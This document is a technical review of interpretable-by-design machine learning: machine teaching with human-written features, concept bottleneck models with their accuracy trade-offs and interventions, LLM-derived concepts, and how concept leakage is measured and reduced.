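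P(word | folder) = (p + F) / (sum of p + F over all words),

where F is how often the word occurs in that folder's training messages and p is an extra count, usually 1. Users could add and remove words, or drag a bar to change p. Suppose that "goalie" occurs once in the hockey messages and never in the baseball ones, and that the totals for the two folders are about equal. The word is then evidence for hockey at odds of 2 to 1. If a user raises p for hockey to 9, the odds become about 10 to 1.

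Kulesza and colleagues recruited 77 people with little or no programming experience. Forty of them used the full program, while the other 37 could only label messages and saw no explanations. After 30 minutes, everyone had to explain how the program would classify some new messages.

| What the participant had to recognise | Maximum | Labels only | Full program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obvious words | 8 | 6.7 | 7.3 |
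| Subtle words | 8 | 2.8 | 6.8 |
| Effect of folder size | 8 | 0.6 | 1.8 |
| Total | 24 | 10.4 | 15.8 |

Most of the difference came from subtle words, which have no evident link to a topic but happened to occur in its training messages. People who had used the full program could see a list of the important words during the test, so the result shows that they could read and apply the list, not that they remembered how the model worked. They did much worse on questions about folder size. The program favors the folder with more messages and showed this in a bar chart, but most people in both groups failed every question about it.

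People who used the full program also built better classifiers with fewer labels. Kulesza and colleagues measured performance with the F1 score, which combines the share of a classifier's positive answers that are right with the share of real positives it finds. The full-program group averaged 0.85 after labeling an average of 47 messages, while the labels-only group averaged 0.77 after labeling 182. But when the researchers retrained the classifiers on every word in the labeled messages, the labels-only group scored higher, at 0.94 compared with 0.87. The best classifiers therefore came from more labels and a much longer list of words, which would have been harder to read.

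This is good evidence that people understand a model better when they can see and edit its features. It is weaker evidence that features written by people are clearer than features chosen automatically, because the group that only labeled never saw the words in its classifiers, even though those classifiers were smaller (ten words each, compared with an average of about 36).

### When corrections don't generalise

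Simard and colleagues claim that features chosen by a teacher are immune to overfitting (fitting a model to accidents of its training data) because the teacher judges them by their meaning. Their teaching process makes this doubtful, since the teacher adds features in response to particular errors.

In *Local Decision Pitfalls in Interactive Machine Learning*, Wu, Weld and Heer (2019) tested a simpler kind of correction. They gave 25 people with machine learning experience a classifier that judged whether film reviews were positive or negative. Each person saw 56 words, one at a time, and decided whether the model should keep using them. For each word, the screen showed examples of it in use and the model's F1 score on 100 reviews with and without it. How positive or negative a word sounded influenced people's decisions about three times as much as the reported change in the score.

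People could see the average F1 on the 100 reviews used for feedback, and they raised it from 0.767 to 0.807. On 2,500 other reviews, the average went from 0.774 to 0.763, a change small enough to be chance, so they had not improved the model.

Wu and colleagues then simulated 97,200 such sessions with different data, algorithms and ways of choosing. One simulated user fixed the worst misclassified document first, much as a teacher in the loop might, but this didn't help on average either. The changes helped slightly with 500 texts and did slight harm with 5,000. This fits the view of Simard and colleagues that teaching is most useful where labeled data is scarce.

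The study doesn't refute machine teaching, because nobody in it wrote a new feature or grouped words by meaning. People could only delete words from a model that began with about 6,460 features, which would hardly have made it more readable. Wu and colleagues suggest giving people higher-level features. Raghavan, Madani and Jones had found earlier, in *InterActive Feature Selection*, that feedback about features has considerable potential if an oracle can identify the most predictive ones; real teachers have to guess which those are.

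### What people can't write down

Writing features takes time. Jandot and colleagues spent 2.4 hours on the health classifier and 1.7 hours on the music one, including labeling. At two hours each, a thousand such classifiers would take one person about a year of full-time work. In *Machine Teaching by Domain Experts*, Pinhanez (2019) favors letting experts teach machines directly. He says an older approach, knowledge engineering, produced few successful systems in most fields because it needed an intermediary to extract the expert's knowledge and structure it for a machine.

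Experts also can't state all of their knowledge. Simard and colleagues write that teachers don't know what program runs in their heads when they label an example, and that if they did, they could write it down and wouldn't need machine learning. *AnchorViz* (Suh, Ghorashi and colleagues, 2019), a later paper from the same group, calls it unrealistic to expect people to list every relevant concept in advance. The loop helps because the teacher only has to say what distinguishes two particular examples, which is easier. But an answer like "this cup has a handle" is useful only if she can turn it into a feature. She can't write a rule for handles in terms of pixels, so she has to train a handle detector from labeled pictures, and people may not be able to tell how that detector works.

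Existing expertise can supply useful features for classifying text. *How Human-Like Are Large Language Models* (2026) uses linguistic features from Douglas Biber's framework for studying how language varies between kinds of text. A logistic regression on these features alone distinguished human-written from machine-written text with an AUROC above 0.9 in every kind of text tested. Linguists had already defined the features, so nobody had to work out how people recognise machine-written text.

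### Readable parts, puzzling totals

Even when people understand every feature, they may not understand its role in the model. Qu, Arguello and Wang give the example of product reviews in which the word "problems" predicts a positive review. This may be because satisfied customers write "no problems", but the weight alone doesn't show that. A teacher who deleted the word because it looked like a mistake might make the model worse.

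A feature can also favor the wrong answer in a particular case. *Detecting undisclosed LLM-generated content in parliamentary texts* (2026) describes a classifier that adds up a weight for each word and labels a text machine-written if the total is positive. One human-written text contained "constructive", which has a strongly positive weight, but its total was −11.8, so the classifier labeled it correctly. Anyone can check that sum, but someone who looked only at the most striking words could easily predict the wrong answer. Looking at every feature is practical with 25 but not with 7,000.

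### Features proposed by a language model

Language models can now do much of the feature writing. In *Evolving LLM-Generated Features for Interpretable Classification* (2026), Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 proposes features as yes-or-no questions in plain language, such as whether a text explicitly criticises a product or service. The same model answers every question for every text, and a logistic regression combines the answers to classify the text. Over several rounds, the system revises the questions based on how well the classifier performs and which features mattered.

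This could save most of the teacher's time. It also avoids the limits of word lists, because a question can cover criticism without listing all the ways to criticise. A person can still read the questions and their weights, and remove any question that shouldn't affect the decision. But choosing questions by their effect on performance risks the kind of overfitting that Wu and colleagues found, so the final classifier needs testing on texts that weren't used to choose the questions.

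The answers also come from a large monolithic model. The logistic regression shows how much a "yes" counted, but not why the language model produced it, such as whether explicit criticism or just a negative tone led to the answer. People could check the model by answering the same questions for a sample of texts. Even if agreement were high, many texts could still have at least one wrong answer. If the model were right 95% of the time on each of 20 questions, and its mistakes were independent, it would answer all 20 correctly for only 36% of texts.

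## How does a concept bottleneck work, and what does it cost?

A concept bottleneck makes concepts learned from labeled examples, such as "red wing", the only route from the input to the answer. One part of the model, g, turns the input x into a short list of concepts c, and another part, f, turns that list into a label y:

c = g(x), y = f(c).

If the model names bird species, f receives numbers for "red wing" and "long beak" but never the photograph.

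*Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) describes a simple way to turn an ordinary network into a bottleneck. The method resizes one layer to have one unit per concept and adds a penalty when the units' outputs differ from the teacher's concept labels. The idea was older, but ordinary networks had become more accurate than earlier versions.

Only part of such a model is readable. In the bird classifier, f is a single linear layer with 112 weights for each species, which a patient person could read. The other part, g, is the large vision network Inception-v3, which is as opaque as it would be in any other model.

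### Correcting a concept

Suppose f gives one species the score

s = 3·(red wing) + 2·(long beak) − 4

and turns it into a probability with a sigmoid. For a photograph taken in poor light, g predicts 0.2 for "red wing" and 0.9 for "long beak". The score is 0.6 + 1.8 − 4 = −1.6 and the probability is about 0.17, so the model rejects the species. An expert looks at the photograph, sees that the wing is red, and replaces 0.2 with 1. The score becomes 3 + 1.8 − 4 = 0.8 and the probability about 0.69. She only had to recognise the color of a wing, not the species.

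This correction is an intervention. The concept has a weight of 3, so changing its value by 0.8 changes the score by exactly 3 × 0.8 = 2.4. Koh and colleagues point out that with a probe on an ordinary network, it is unclear how to change one concept alone.

The intervention changes a value in the model, not a fact about the world. Swelling may help predict arthritis without causing it. Correcting the model's value for swelling could then improve the prediction, even if reducing the swelling would do nothing for the patient's arthritis.

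### Training the two parts

Koh and colleagues compare three ways to train a bottleneck. In independent training, g learns to predict the concept labels, while f learns separately to predict the answer from the teacher's true concepts. In sequential training, g learns in the same way, but f then learns from g's predictions, including their errors. In joint training, both parts learn together by minimising

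L = L_Y + λ Σⱼ L_Cⱼ,

where L_Y is the loss for the label, L_Cⱼ is the loss for concept j, and λ sets how much the concepts count.

Suppose the bird above belongs to the species and has a red wing and a long beak. Before the correction, the label loss is −log 0.17, or about 1.8, and the two concept losses add up to about 1.7. With λ = 1, the concept losses make up nearly half of the total loss. With λ = 0.01, they make up about 1%, so training can improve the label prediction while making the concept predictions worse.

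The choice of training method also affects what a correction does. Suppose g predicts 0.6 for birds with red wings and 0.2 for the others. If a red wing should raise the score by 3, sequential training has to give it a weight of 7.5, because 7.5 × 0.4 = 3. An expert who changes 0.2 to 1 then raises the score by 6, twice as much as intended. Independent training fits f to concept values of 0 or 1, so the correction has the intended effect. But when nobody makes a correction, f receives values such as 0.6, which were not in its training data.

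### Birds and knees

Koh and colleagues tested these models on two tasks. The first was to grade arthritis in about 36,000 knee X-rays on a scale from 0 to 3, using ten concepts that radiologists already use to decide the grade, such as bone spurs and narrowing of the joint space. The second was to identify 200 bird species in the CUB dataset, which has 11,788 photographs, using 112 concepts such as wing color and beak shape.

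| Model | Knees: root mean square error, in grades | Birds: wrong species |
|---|---|---|
| Independent bottleneck | 0.435 | 24.0% |
| Sequential bottleneck | 0.418 | 24.3% |
| Joint bottleneck | 0.418 | 19.9% |
| Ordinary network | 0.441 | 17.5% |

On the knee task, the bottleneck did not increase error and may have reduced it. The sequential model needed only about a quarter of the training data to match the ordinary network. On the bird task, the ordinary network made fewer errors than every bottleneck model.

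Koh and colleagues offer a partial explanation based on linear regression. With d inputs, k concepts, and noise of variance σ_C² in the concepts and σ_Y² in the label, they prove that with large amounts of data

(excess error with bottleneck) / (excess error without) ≤ ((k/d)σ_Y² + σ_C²) / (σ_Y² + σ_C²).

With 1,000 inputs and 10 concepts, if the label's noise variance is 4 and the concepts' is 1, the bottleneck model has at most about 21% of the ordinary model's excess error. Swapping the variances raises that limit to about 80%. A few reliable concepts therefore help a lot if they contain what the task needs, as this calculation assumes.

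Corrections helped on both tasks. For knees, correcting two concepts cut the error from over 0.4 to about 0.3. With all ten corrected, the independent model did best, although it had been slightly worse without corrections. For birds, accuracy improved substantially, but only after corrections to several groups of concepts, such as all the wing colors.

A program made these corrections by copying the true labels, so the results don't show how well people would do. For birds, Koh and colleagues also assumed that experts never misjudge a concept. In a joint model for knees trained with λ = 0.01, correcting the concepts slightly increased the error. Corrections also helped less when f was linear than when it was a small network, even though the two were about equally accurate beforehand. Koh and colleagues couldn't explain this difference, which is inconvenient because the linear version is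 easier to read.

The researchers also tested the models after changing a misleading pattern in the training data. They cut the birds out of their photographs, pasted each species onto its own kind of background, and then switched the backgrounds for the test. The ordinary network misidentified 62.7% of the birds, while the bottleneck models misidentified 48% to 50%. Many species share a concept such as "black wing", so it appeared against many backgrounds in training, which made the background a poor clue to whether a bird had black wings.

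### The price of a list of concepts

Training a concept bottleneck requires labels for concepts as well as answers. The original CUB dataset has 312 attributes for each photograph, or about 3.7 million judgments in total. Koh and colleagues note that concept labels can still be worth the money in medicine, where asking a doctor to annotate an existing X-ray may cost less than obtaining a new one.

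Concept labels may also be wrong. One crowd worker judged each bird photograph, so Koh and colleagues took a majority vote for each species and gave all its photographs the same concepts. In *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB*, Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026) found that these labels agree with the original judgments only about 82% of the time. The two can differ because some photographs don't show the bird's legs, and because males and females of a species may look different. When Saralajew and colleagues trained classifiers on the original judgments alone, the best one identified only 37.5% of the birds correctly, whereas bottlenecks often exceed 70%. The bottlenecks may detect finer visual evidence than a yes-or-no label records, but some of the difference may be leakage, which is information in a concept's value beyond what the concept's name describes.

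Even when the concept labels are perfect, a list that leaves out something the task needs limits accuracy. In *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models*, Kalampalikis, Gupta and colleagues (2025) used small pictures of ten kinds of clothing and accessories. Their eight concepts included "tops", but none separated T-shirts, pullovers and shirts. The concepts sorted the ten kinds into only six groups, so a classifier that knew every concept could get just one kind in each group right, or 60% of the pictures. An ordinary network reached 92.7%. Adding three concepts about seasons raised the limit to 100%.

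An expert can't correct a concept that isn't on the list. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) shows this with a synthetic task about robots, on which an ordinary network is 88% accurate. One bottleneck used a list that described the robots' feet only by the shapes seen in training. Even with every concept on the list set to its correct value, it was still about two points less accurate than the ordinary network. On the affected robots it was right 77% of the time, compared with 91% for a bottleneck with the right concepts.

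A side channel can make up for missing concepts by passing unnamed numbers from the image straight to f. In the clothing experiment, it raised the accuracy of Kalampalikis and colleagues' model from 57.1% to 92.4%. But part of the answer then no longer depends on the concepts, so correcting a concept leaves that part unchanged. Kalampalikis and colleagues therefore switched off the whole side channel at random during training, which made f rely more on the concepts. The more often they did this, the more accuracy improved when they corrected concepts.

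### Richer concepts from the same teacher

Later bottlenecks differ in the human input they need. *Hyperbolic Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) compares some that require concept labels, boxes around objects, hierarchies, logical rules or graphs of relations, and others that require no extra labels.

Concept embedding models keep the human labels but replace the single number for each concept with two learned vectors, one for when the concept is present and one for when it is absent, which gives f more information. *Chat-CBM* (He, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) compared several models on the CUB bird dataset using the same vision network. A plain bottleneck was 75.2% accurate, concept embeddings 79.9%, and an ordinary network 82.5%.

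A concept embedding model still learns its concepts from a person's labels for the birds, but it is harder to interpret. A person can understand a score of 0.2 for "red wing", but not the vector that goes with it. Saralajew and colleagues found that the scores alone weren't enough to reconstruct the model's answers, because some of the information about the species was only in the vectors.

### Fitting a bottleneck to a trained model

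Another way to reduce labeling is to start with a trained vision network and leave it unchanged. A post-hoc concept bottleneck finds a direction for each concept in the network's representation h, much as a linear probe does, and then trains f on the resulting scores. The teacher supplies examples for each concept but doesn't have to label every concept throughout the training set.

Tapli, Bouniot and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models*, identify a serious problem with this design. If both steps are linear, the scores are W_c h and the answer is

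W_f W_c h = W h,

which is just an ordinary linear classifier. Suppose that h has two numbers and that two meaningless concepts have the scores c₁ = h₁ + h₂ and c₂ = h₁ − h₂. If the task depends only on h₁, f can recover it as (c₁ + c₂)/2. It doesn't matter what anyone calls c₁ and c₂. With random strings as concepts, such a bottleneck was still more than 85% accurate on ImageNet100, a set of photographs in 100 categories.

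Tapli and colleagues put a ReLU inside the step that computes the concepts, so the two steps no longer collapse into one. Meaningless concepts then lowered accuracy by about 25 points. This is an improvement, but such a small drop suggests that meaningless concepts still carry a good deal of information about the answer.

Stammer, Rao and colleagues (2026), in *AnyBottle*, don't ask people for concepts at all. A sparse autoencoder first extracts a large pool of unnamed directions from the trained network. An ordinary classifier, trained on the same representations, then acts as the teacher. In each round, the method computes the residual R, the part of the teacher's output that the chosen concepts can't yet explain, and gives every candidate concept the score

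‖cⱼᵀR‖ / ‖cⱼ‖,

where cⱼ lists the concept's activations for all the inputs. Suppose the residuals for four images are 2, 0, 2 and 0. A concept with activations 1, 0, 1 and 0 scores 4/√2, or about 2.8. One that is equally active for all four images scores 4/2 = 2, so the method prefers the concept that is active only where the explanation fails.

Stammer and colleagues report accuracy close to the teacher's, with about a tenth as many concepts as other methods that need no concept labels. The shorter list is easier to check. However, a program chooses the concepts because they help imitate an opaque classifier, and they are named only afterwards. Some may have no good name, and Stammer and colleagues recommend that a person check the program's suggestions.

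### Concepts from a language model

A language model can also write the list of concepts. In label-free bottlenecks, GPT-3 proposed concepts that might describe each category, given the category's name. A vision-language model such as CLIP can then score how well each concept fits each image. It represents images and phrases as vectors in the same space, and the score is based on the angle between them.

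The language model now selects the concepts and the vision-language model determines which images show them, so the supervision comes from two monolithic models. This costs far less than employing annotators, but nobody has checked whether the score for "long beak" is high for birds with long beaks. Some proposed concepts aren't visible in an image. *Caption Bottleneck Models* (Cagliyan, Ozdemir and colleagues, 2026) mentions a bottleneck that used information about where a bird breeds to explain the classification of a photograph.

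He and colleagues consider it almost impossible for users to correct these models directly, because the models rely on hundreds or thousands of concepts with noisy scores. An expert who notices a wrong answer has no practical way to find the concept that caused it.

### Words as the bottleneck

Recent versions pass written language instead of a list of scores. Chat-CBM, proposed by He and colleagues, keeps a concept predictor but writes its results as phrases such as "wing color: black". An ordinary f selects a few likely species, and a language model chooses among them using the phrases, some examples and optional descriptions of each species. A user can correct the model by writing that the eye is white, or mention a crest even if "crest" was not on the concept list.

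With Llama 3 70B as the language model, Chat-CBM was 81.5% accurate on birds, a point below the ordinary network. In the bird version, the concepts still come from human labels, but the language model and the species descriptions also supply knowledge. With a smaller language model, adding the descriptions raised accuracy from 65.5% to 77.5%. However, f no longer has weights that anyone can read. With a linear f, anyone can check the sum that produced the answer. The language model writes an explanation with its answer, but the explanation may not match how it reached that answer.

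Cagliyan and colleagues use captions instead of a concept list. A vision-language model writes five captions for each bird photograph, and a program deletes the names of species and groups of birds. A smaller language model, RoBERTa, then predicts the species from the text alone. To find out which phrases matter, the researchers delete a phrase and measure how much the score for the species falls.

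This model identified 76.9% of the birds, while Tapli and colleagues report 86.7% for theirs, though the two use different vision models. The system now learns mainly from the vision-language model. People can read everything that reaches the classifier, but neither the model that generates the captions nor the one that processes them is transparent. There is also no fixed list of features to compare across photographs, so a missing phrase could mean that the bird lacks a feature or that the caption didn't mention it.

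Cagliyan and colleagues also tested corrections on the 20 species that their model confused most. Adding one phrase typical of the right species raised accuracy from 41.7% to 55.5%, but they chose the phrase using the known answer rather than by looking at the bird. In tests by He and colleagues on datasets without concept labels, the language model that made the corrections was also given the right category. These results show that the models respond to new text, but probably overstate how much a user who doesn't know the answer could help.

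*Language Bottleneck Models for Qualitative Knowledge State Modeling* (2025) uses a written summary of what a student knows as the bottleneck for predicting how the student will answer future questions. Such a summary can include things that a fixed list of concepts would miss.

### How large is the accuracy gap now?

The fairest comparisons use the same vision network with and without a bottleneck. For ImageNet100 and Places365, the ordinary model in this table is a linear probe on that network.

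| Task | Source of concepts | Ordinary model | Bottleneck | Measured by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUB birds | human labels | 82.5% | 75.2% | He and colleagues |
| CUB birds | human labels | 74.9% | 73.8% | Kalampalikis and colleagues |
| 50 kinds of animal | human labels | 95.3% | 92.3% | He and colleagues |
| White blood cells | human labels | 99.7% | 98.8% | He and colleagues |
| ImageNet100, ResNet-50 | GPT-3 | 91.3% | 85.5% | Tapli and colleagues |
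| ImageNet100, Perception Encoder | GPT-3 | 96.6% | 96.1% | Tapli and colleagues |
| Places365 scenes, ResNet-50 | GPT-3 | 47.3% | 35.4% | Tapli and colleagues |

Even for the same birds, the gap ranges from about one point to seven. The training method alone can make a large difference. In Koh and colleagues' experiments, the gap for birds was 6.8 points with sequential training and 2.4 with joint training, which lets the concepts change to suit the task.

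A better vision network also seems to help. On ImageNet100, Tapli and colleagues reduced the gap to less than half a point by switching to a stronger network (the Perception Encoder) and scoring the concepts with a different vision-language model. On Places365, however, their bottleneck recognised about a quarter fewer scenes than the linear probe, even though they trained it to imitate the probe's predictions.

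## Do supplied concepts keep the meaning they were given?

A bottleneck can be more accurate than its concepts should allow if their values contain extra information. Suppose the right answer is "yes" whenever at least one of two concepts, c₁ and c₂, is true. Each is true half the time, independently of the other, and the teacher supplies labels only for c₁. Joint training, in which g and f learn together, might then produce these values:

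| c₁ | c₂ | Right answer | Model's value for c₁ |
|---|---|---|---|
| true | true | yes | 0.9 |
| true | false | yes | 0.9 |
| false | true | yes | 0.4 |
| false | false | no | 0.1 |

With a cut-off of 0.5 for "true", the model is always right about c₁. But if f instead answers "yes" to everything above 0.25, it is right in all four cases. Someone who knew only whether c₁ was true could reach 75% at best, because they would have to guess whenever it was false. The extra 25 percentage points are leakage, which occurs because the value named c₁ also depends on c₂.

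Leakage makes corrections unreliable. In the third row, an expert might see that c₁ is false and replace 0.4 with 0. The model was already right about c₁, but the replacement erases the hint about c₂ and changes the answer from a correct "yes" to an incorrect "no". If the expert replaced every value with the true one, accuracy would fall from 100% to 75%.

*Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues, 2025) describes how this could happen in medicine. A model recommends cancer treatments from a biopsy, using concepts such as the tumor's grade (how aggressive it looks under a microscope). The right treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread, which isn't one of the model's concepts. If training stores hints about the cancer's spread in the value for grade, a doctor who corrects the grade may change the recommendation for reasons unrelated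 to grade.

### The first demonstrations

In *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021) looked for leakage by training models with only one concept in the bottleneck. They used the knee X-rays from Koh and colleagues' experiments and trained a model for each of the ten concepts. For comparison, they predicted the arthritis grade from the true value of the same concept. The table gives the error in grades, and the middle column shows the lowest and highest error among the ten single concepts.

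| Model | One concept | All ten concepts |
|---|---|---|
| Joint bottleneck | 0.44–0.50 | 0.42 |
| Sequential bottleneck | 0.56–0.76 | 0.42 |
| Independent bottleneck | 0.58–0.79 | 0.44 |
| True concepts | 0.59–0.80 | 0.16 |

The joint models did almost as well with one concept as with ten. The best one-concept model had an error of 0.44, about the same as an ordinary network without concepts, although the lowest error possible from the true value of that concept was 0.80. The model's value for the concept must have carried a good deal of other information about the knee. The sequential and independent models stayed much closer to the true concepts. But in nine of the ten cases, the sequential model had a slightly lower error than the true concept allowed, so it may have passed on a little extra information too.

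Mahinpei and colleagues also demonstrated leakage in 2021. *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues, 2025) reports that Mahinpei's group found a weaker form of it even with hard concepts, where f receives only "true" or "false" instead of a number in between. A hard value can leak information only by being wrong. In the example above, g could call c₁ true in the third row as well. The final answer would then always be right, but g would be wrong about c₁ a quarter of the time, which a teacher could notice.

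Margeloiu and colleagues also used saliency maps to find which parts of a bird photograph affected each concept. For "wing pattern", the maps highlighted the entire bird. For "leg color", none of the methods they tried highlighted the leg. This was true of both the joint and independent models. The independent g never learned from the final answers, so leakage from them can't be the whole explanation.

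The concept labels are a more likely explanation. Every training photograph of a species has the same labels, so g can predict leg color from anything that identifies the species, such as the shape of the head. It would then predict leg color correctly for ordinary birds but not for one with unusual legs. Margeloiu and colleagues warn that existing saliency methods may not suit concept bottlenecks, so the saliency maps are weaker evidence than the one-concept experiment.

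### Measuring leakage

The simplest measure is surplus accuracy, which Kalampalikis and colleagues define as

Λ = max(accuracy of the model − accuracy of the best predictor that uses the true concepts, 0).

In the opening example, Λ is 25 points. On the clothing pictures described earlier, the true concepts allow only 60% accuracy, but a plain bottleneck reached 91.2%, so Λ was about 31 points. The model also predicted 96.7% of the concepts correctly, so checking only the concepts would have revealed few errors. When Kalampalikis and colleagues replaced the model's concept values with the true ones, its accuracy fell toward 60%.

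Surplus accuracy can't detect leakage when the true concepts already allow perfect accuracy. The 112 bird concepts allow it because each species has its own combination of labels. No classifier can exceed 100%, so Λ is always zero for these birds, however much extra information the concept values contain.

Parisini and colleagues measure information instead. The entropy H(y) is the uncertainty about the answer y, in bits, and the mutual information I(c; y) is the amount by which knowing c reduces it. Let cᵢ be a true concept and ĉᵢ the model's value for it. The concepts-task leakage of that concept is

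CTLᵢ = max(0, [I(ĉᵢ; y) − I(cᵢ; y)] / H(y)).

In the example, the answer is "yes" three times in four, which gives an entropy of 0.81 bits. Knowing c₁ removes 0.31 bits of this uncertainty, and knowing the model's value removes all of it. The score is therefore (0.81 − 0.31) / 0.81, or about 0.62, where 0 means no leakage.

A concept's value can also contain information about other concepts on the list. The corresponding score for two concepts is

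ICLᵢⱼ = max(0, I(ĉᵢ; ĉⱼ) / √(H(ĉᵢ)H(ĉⱼ)) − I(cᵢ; cⱼ) / √(H(cᵢ)H(cⱼ))).

The subtraction matters because some concepts are related in reality. A bird with black wings is more likely to have a black tail, so the values for these two concepts should be related, but no more closely than the true concepts are.

To check these scores, Parisini and colleagues compared two bottlenecks that predicted every concept and every answer correctly on pictures of simple three-dimensional shapes. The models differed only in how strongly training had rewarded correct concepts. When the true concepts replaced the predicted ones, one model stayed as accurate as a classifier trained on the true concepts, while the other ended up 67 points below it. The leakage scores distinguished the two models even though their concept accuracy was the same. Across eight datasets, the correlation between CTL and this loss of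 accuracy ranged from 0.49, on photographs of skin lesions, to 0.84.

Makonnen and colleagues consider all the concepts together and measure

I(y; ĉ | c) = H(y | c) − H(y | ĉ, c),

which is how much the model's values reveal about the answer to someone who already knows the true concepts. In the example this is 0.5 bits. To estimate it, they train one classifier on the true concepts and another on the true concepts plus the model's values, and compare how well the two predict the answer. They tested this mainly on artificial data in which they controlled the leakage. The estimates mostly rose and fell with the real amount, but some were negative, which is impossible for a quantity of information and shows how noisy the method can be.

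### Which designs leak most

Concepts tend to leak more when their values can carry more information. In Parisini and colleagues' experiments, hard concepts with independent training had leakage scores close to zero. Soft concepts, which are probabilities between 0 and 1, leaked more. Logits, the unbounded scores that a sigmoid turns into probabilities, leaked the most. Giving the concept labels more weight in joint training reduced leakage but never eliminated it, and with very high weights the models often failed to learn the task.

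A concept list that omits something the task needs also makes leakage more likely, as in the opening example. When Parisini and colleagues removed a large share of the concepts, leakage increased in 14 of 15 comparisons.

A less obvious cause is a linear f, which many people choose because its weights are easy to read. A linear f can't tell from the true values of A and B whether exactly one of them is true. Joint training can get around this by distorting the values:

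| Case | Value for A | Value for B | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only A is true | 1.0 | 0.4 | 1.4 |
| Only B is true | 0.4 | 1.0 | 1.4 |
| Both are true | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.2 |
| Neither is true | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Every value is on the correct side of 0.5, and f gets every answer right by outputting "yes" when the sum is above 1.3. But if an expert replaces the values with exact zeros and ones, the sums become 1, 1, 2 and 0, and only the last answer is still right. The concept list is complete and f is easy to read, but the model still depends on hidden information. In Parisini and colleagues' experiments, using a linear f on a non-linear task increased leakage in seven of nine comparisons.

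Concept embeddings have the most room for extra information because they use vectors. Parisini and colleagues found that these embeddings leaked with every training setting they tried. They also cite an earlier result on the bird photographs, in which removing up to 90% of the concepts left the accuracy of these models essentially unchanged. If most concepts make no difference to accuracy, a list of concept scores explains the answer poorly.

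Stronger concept training reduced leakage between concepts in ordinary bottlenecks, but in concept embeddings it made each vector more informative about other concepts as well as its own.

Concept embeddings often respond well to corrections, but they can do so even when the model makes little use of the concepts themselves. A correction in these models selects one of two vectors, and training includes random corrections. Training can therefore put better information about the answer into whichever vector matches the truth, so that selecting it improves the answer. Parisini and colleagues found this effect on the bird dataset and on one artificial task, but not on three other datasets.

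### The argument that there was never a bottleneck

*There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega, 2025) traces leakage to the training objective. The usual objective rewards a value for predicting its concept but doesn't penalise it for containing other information. In principle, the value for "red wing" could encode the whole photograph and still satisfy the objective. For instance, 0.9017 could mean that the wing is red (0.90) and that the bird belongs to species 17, although a linear f couldn't decode such a number.

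Their experiments support this. In the pictures of simple shapes, the object's orientation was not on the concept list and did not affect the answer. The concept values of a plain bottleneck still removed 21% of the uncertainty about orientation, beyond what the true concepts revealed. Concept embeddings removed 41%, close to the 43% for an ordinary network.

For unlisted properties that did help with the answer, results were more mixed. On MPI3D, another set of pictures of objects, concept embeddings removed 43% of the uncertainty, an ordinary network 35% and a plain bottleneck 28%. Embeddings removed slightly less than the plain bottleneck on the simple shapes, and the two hardly differed on the birds. So concept embeddings can be less interpretable than plain bottlenecks, as Almudévar and colleagues say, but whether they are depends on the data.

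Their remedy is to add the missing penalty. If zⱼ is the model's score for concept j, training minimises, in essence,

L = L_Y + β Σⱼ L_Cⱼ + γ Σⱼ (zⱼ − tⱼ)²,

where tⱼ is 3 if the concept is true and −3 if it is false. The first two terms are the same as in joint training. The last one pushes all examples with the same concept label toward the same score, which leaves no room for differences between them. In the opening example, a sigmoid gives 0.1 for a score of −2.2 and 0.4 for a score of −0.4. Both should be at −3, so their penalties are about 0.6 and 6.7. Storing the hint about c₂ now costs about ten times as much as leaving it out. Training also adds random noise to the scores, which blurs any small differences that remain.

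### The price of stopping leakage

This penalty and hard concepts both reduce accuracy, sometimes drastically. Almudévar and colleagues report these accuracies, with a deliberately incomplete concept list for each task:

| Model | MPI3D objects | Simple shapes | CIFAR-10 photographs | CUB birds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 100.0% | 100.0% | 72.1% | 77.4% |
| Plain bottleneck | 99.9% | 100.0% | 73.8% | 77.6% |
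| Hard concepts, each predicted with the help of earlier ones | 24.2% | 29.7% | 68.9% | 75.5% |
| Weak penalty | 92.7% | 100.0% | 72.4% | 78.3% |
| Strong penalty | 24.9% | 30.1% | 70.5% | 73.5% |

On the first two tasks, hard concepts and the strong penalty led to nearly the same low accuracy. This suggests that the listed concepts alone support accuracies of only about 25% and 30%, and that the plain bottleneck got the rest of its accuracy from leakage. Almudévar and colleagues don't consider the lost accuracy a defect, because the models still predict the concepts about equally well and only stop using other information. But a classifier that is wrong three times in four has little practical use, even if its concepts carry no leaked information.

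On photographs, the penalty did less harm but also removed less leakage. At full strength, it eliminated the measured leakage on the first two tasks. On CIFAR-10, however, the share of uncertainty removed about unlisted properties fell only from 18.5% to 17.6%, and on the birds from 3.8% to 2.4%. Corrections became more reliable even though much of the leakage remained. Almudévar and colleagues acknowledge that removing it completely remains difficult for more varied images.

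Margeloiu and colleagues favor independent training because f then never learns to use hidden hints. With a full list of bird concepts, independent training was about four points less accurate than joint training, but the gap can be much larger when the list is incomplete. In the one-concept knee experiment, independent training raised the error from 0.44 to 0.79 grades.

Kalampalikis and colleagues let a person decide which concepts each answer may depend on and remove all other connections. In the clothing experiment, this reduced the surplus from about 30 points to zero without hard concepts or a penalty, but accuracy fell to about 57%. The method stops f from using hints about shirts in the value for "shoes". It wouldn't have helped in the opening example, where the answer properly depends on c₁ and the hint is in c₁'s own value.

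Parisini and colleagues therefore recommend testing the concept list before building the model, by training several classifiers on the true concepts. If even a complex classifier does badly and nobody can supply more concepts, they conclude that the task doesn't suit a concept-based approach with the data available.

### A defense of leakage

Espinosa Zarlenga, who earlier led the work that introduced concept embeddings, argues the opposite in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026), concluding that researchers should control leakage instead of trying to eliminate it. Most real concept lists are incomplete, and giving up on every task with an incomplete list would leave concept-based models with few uses.

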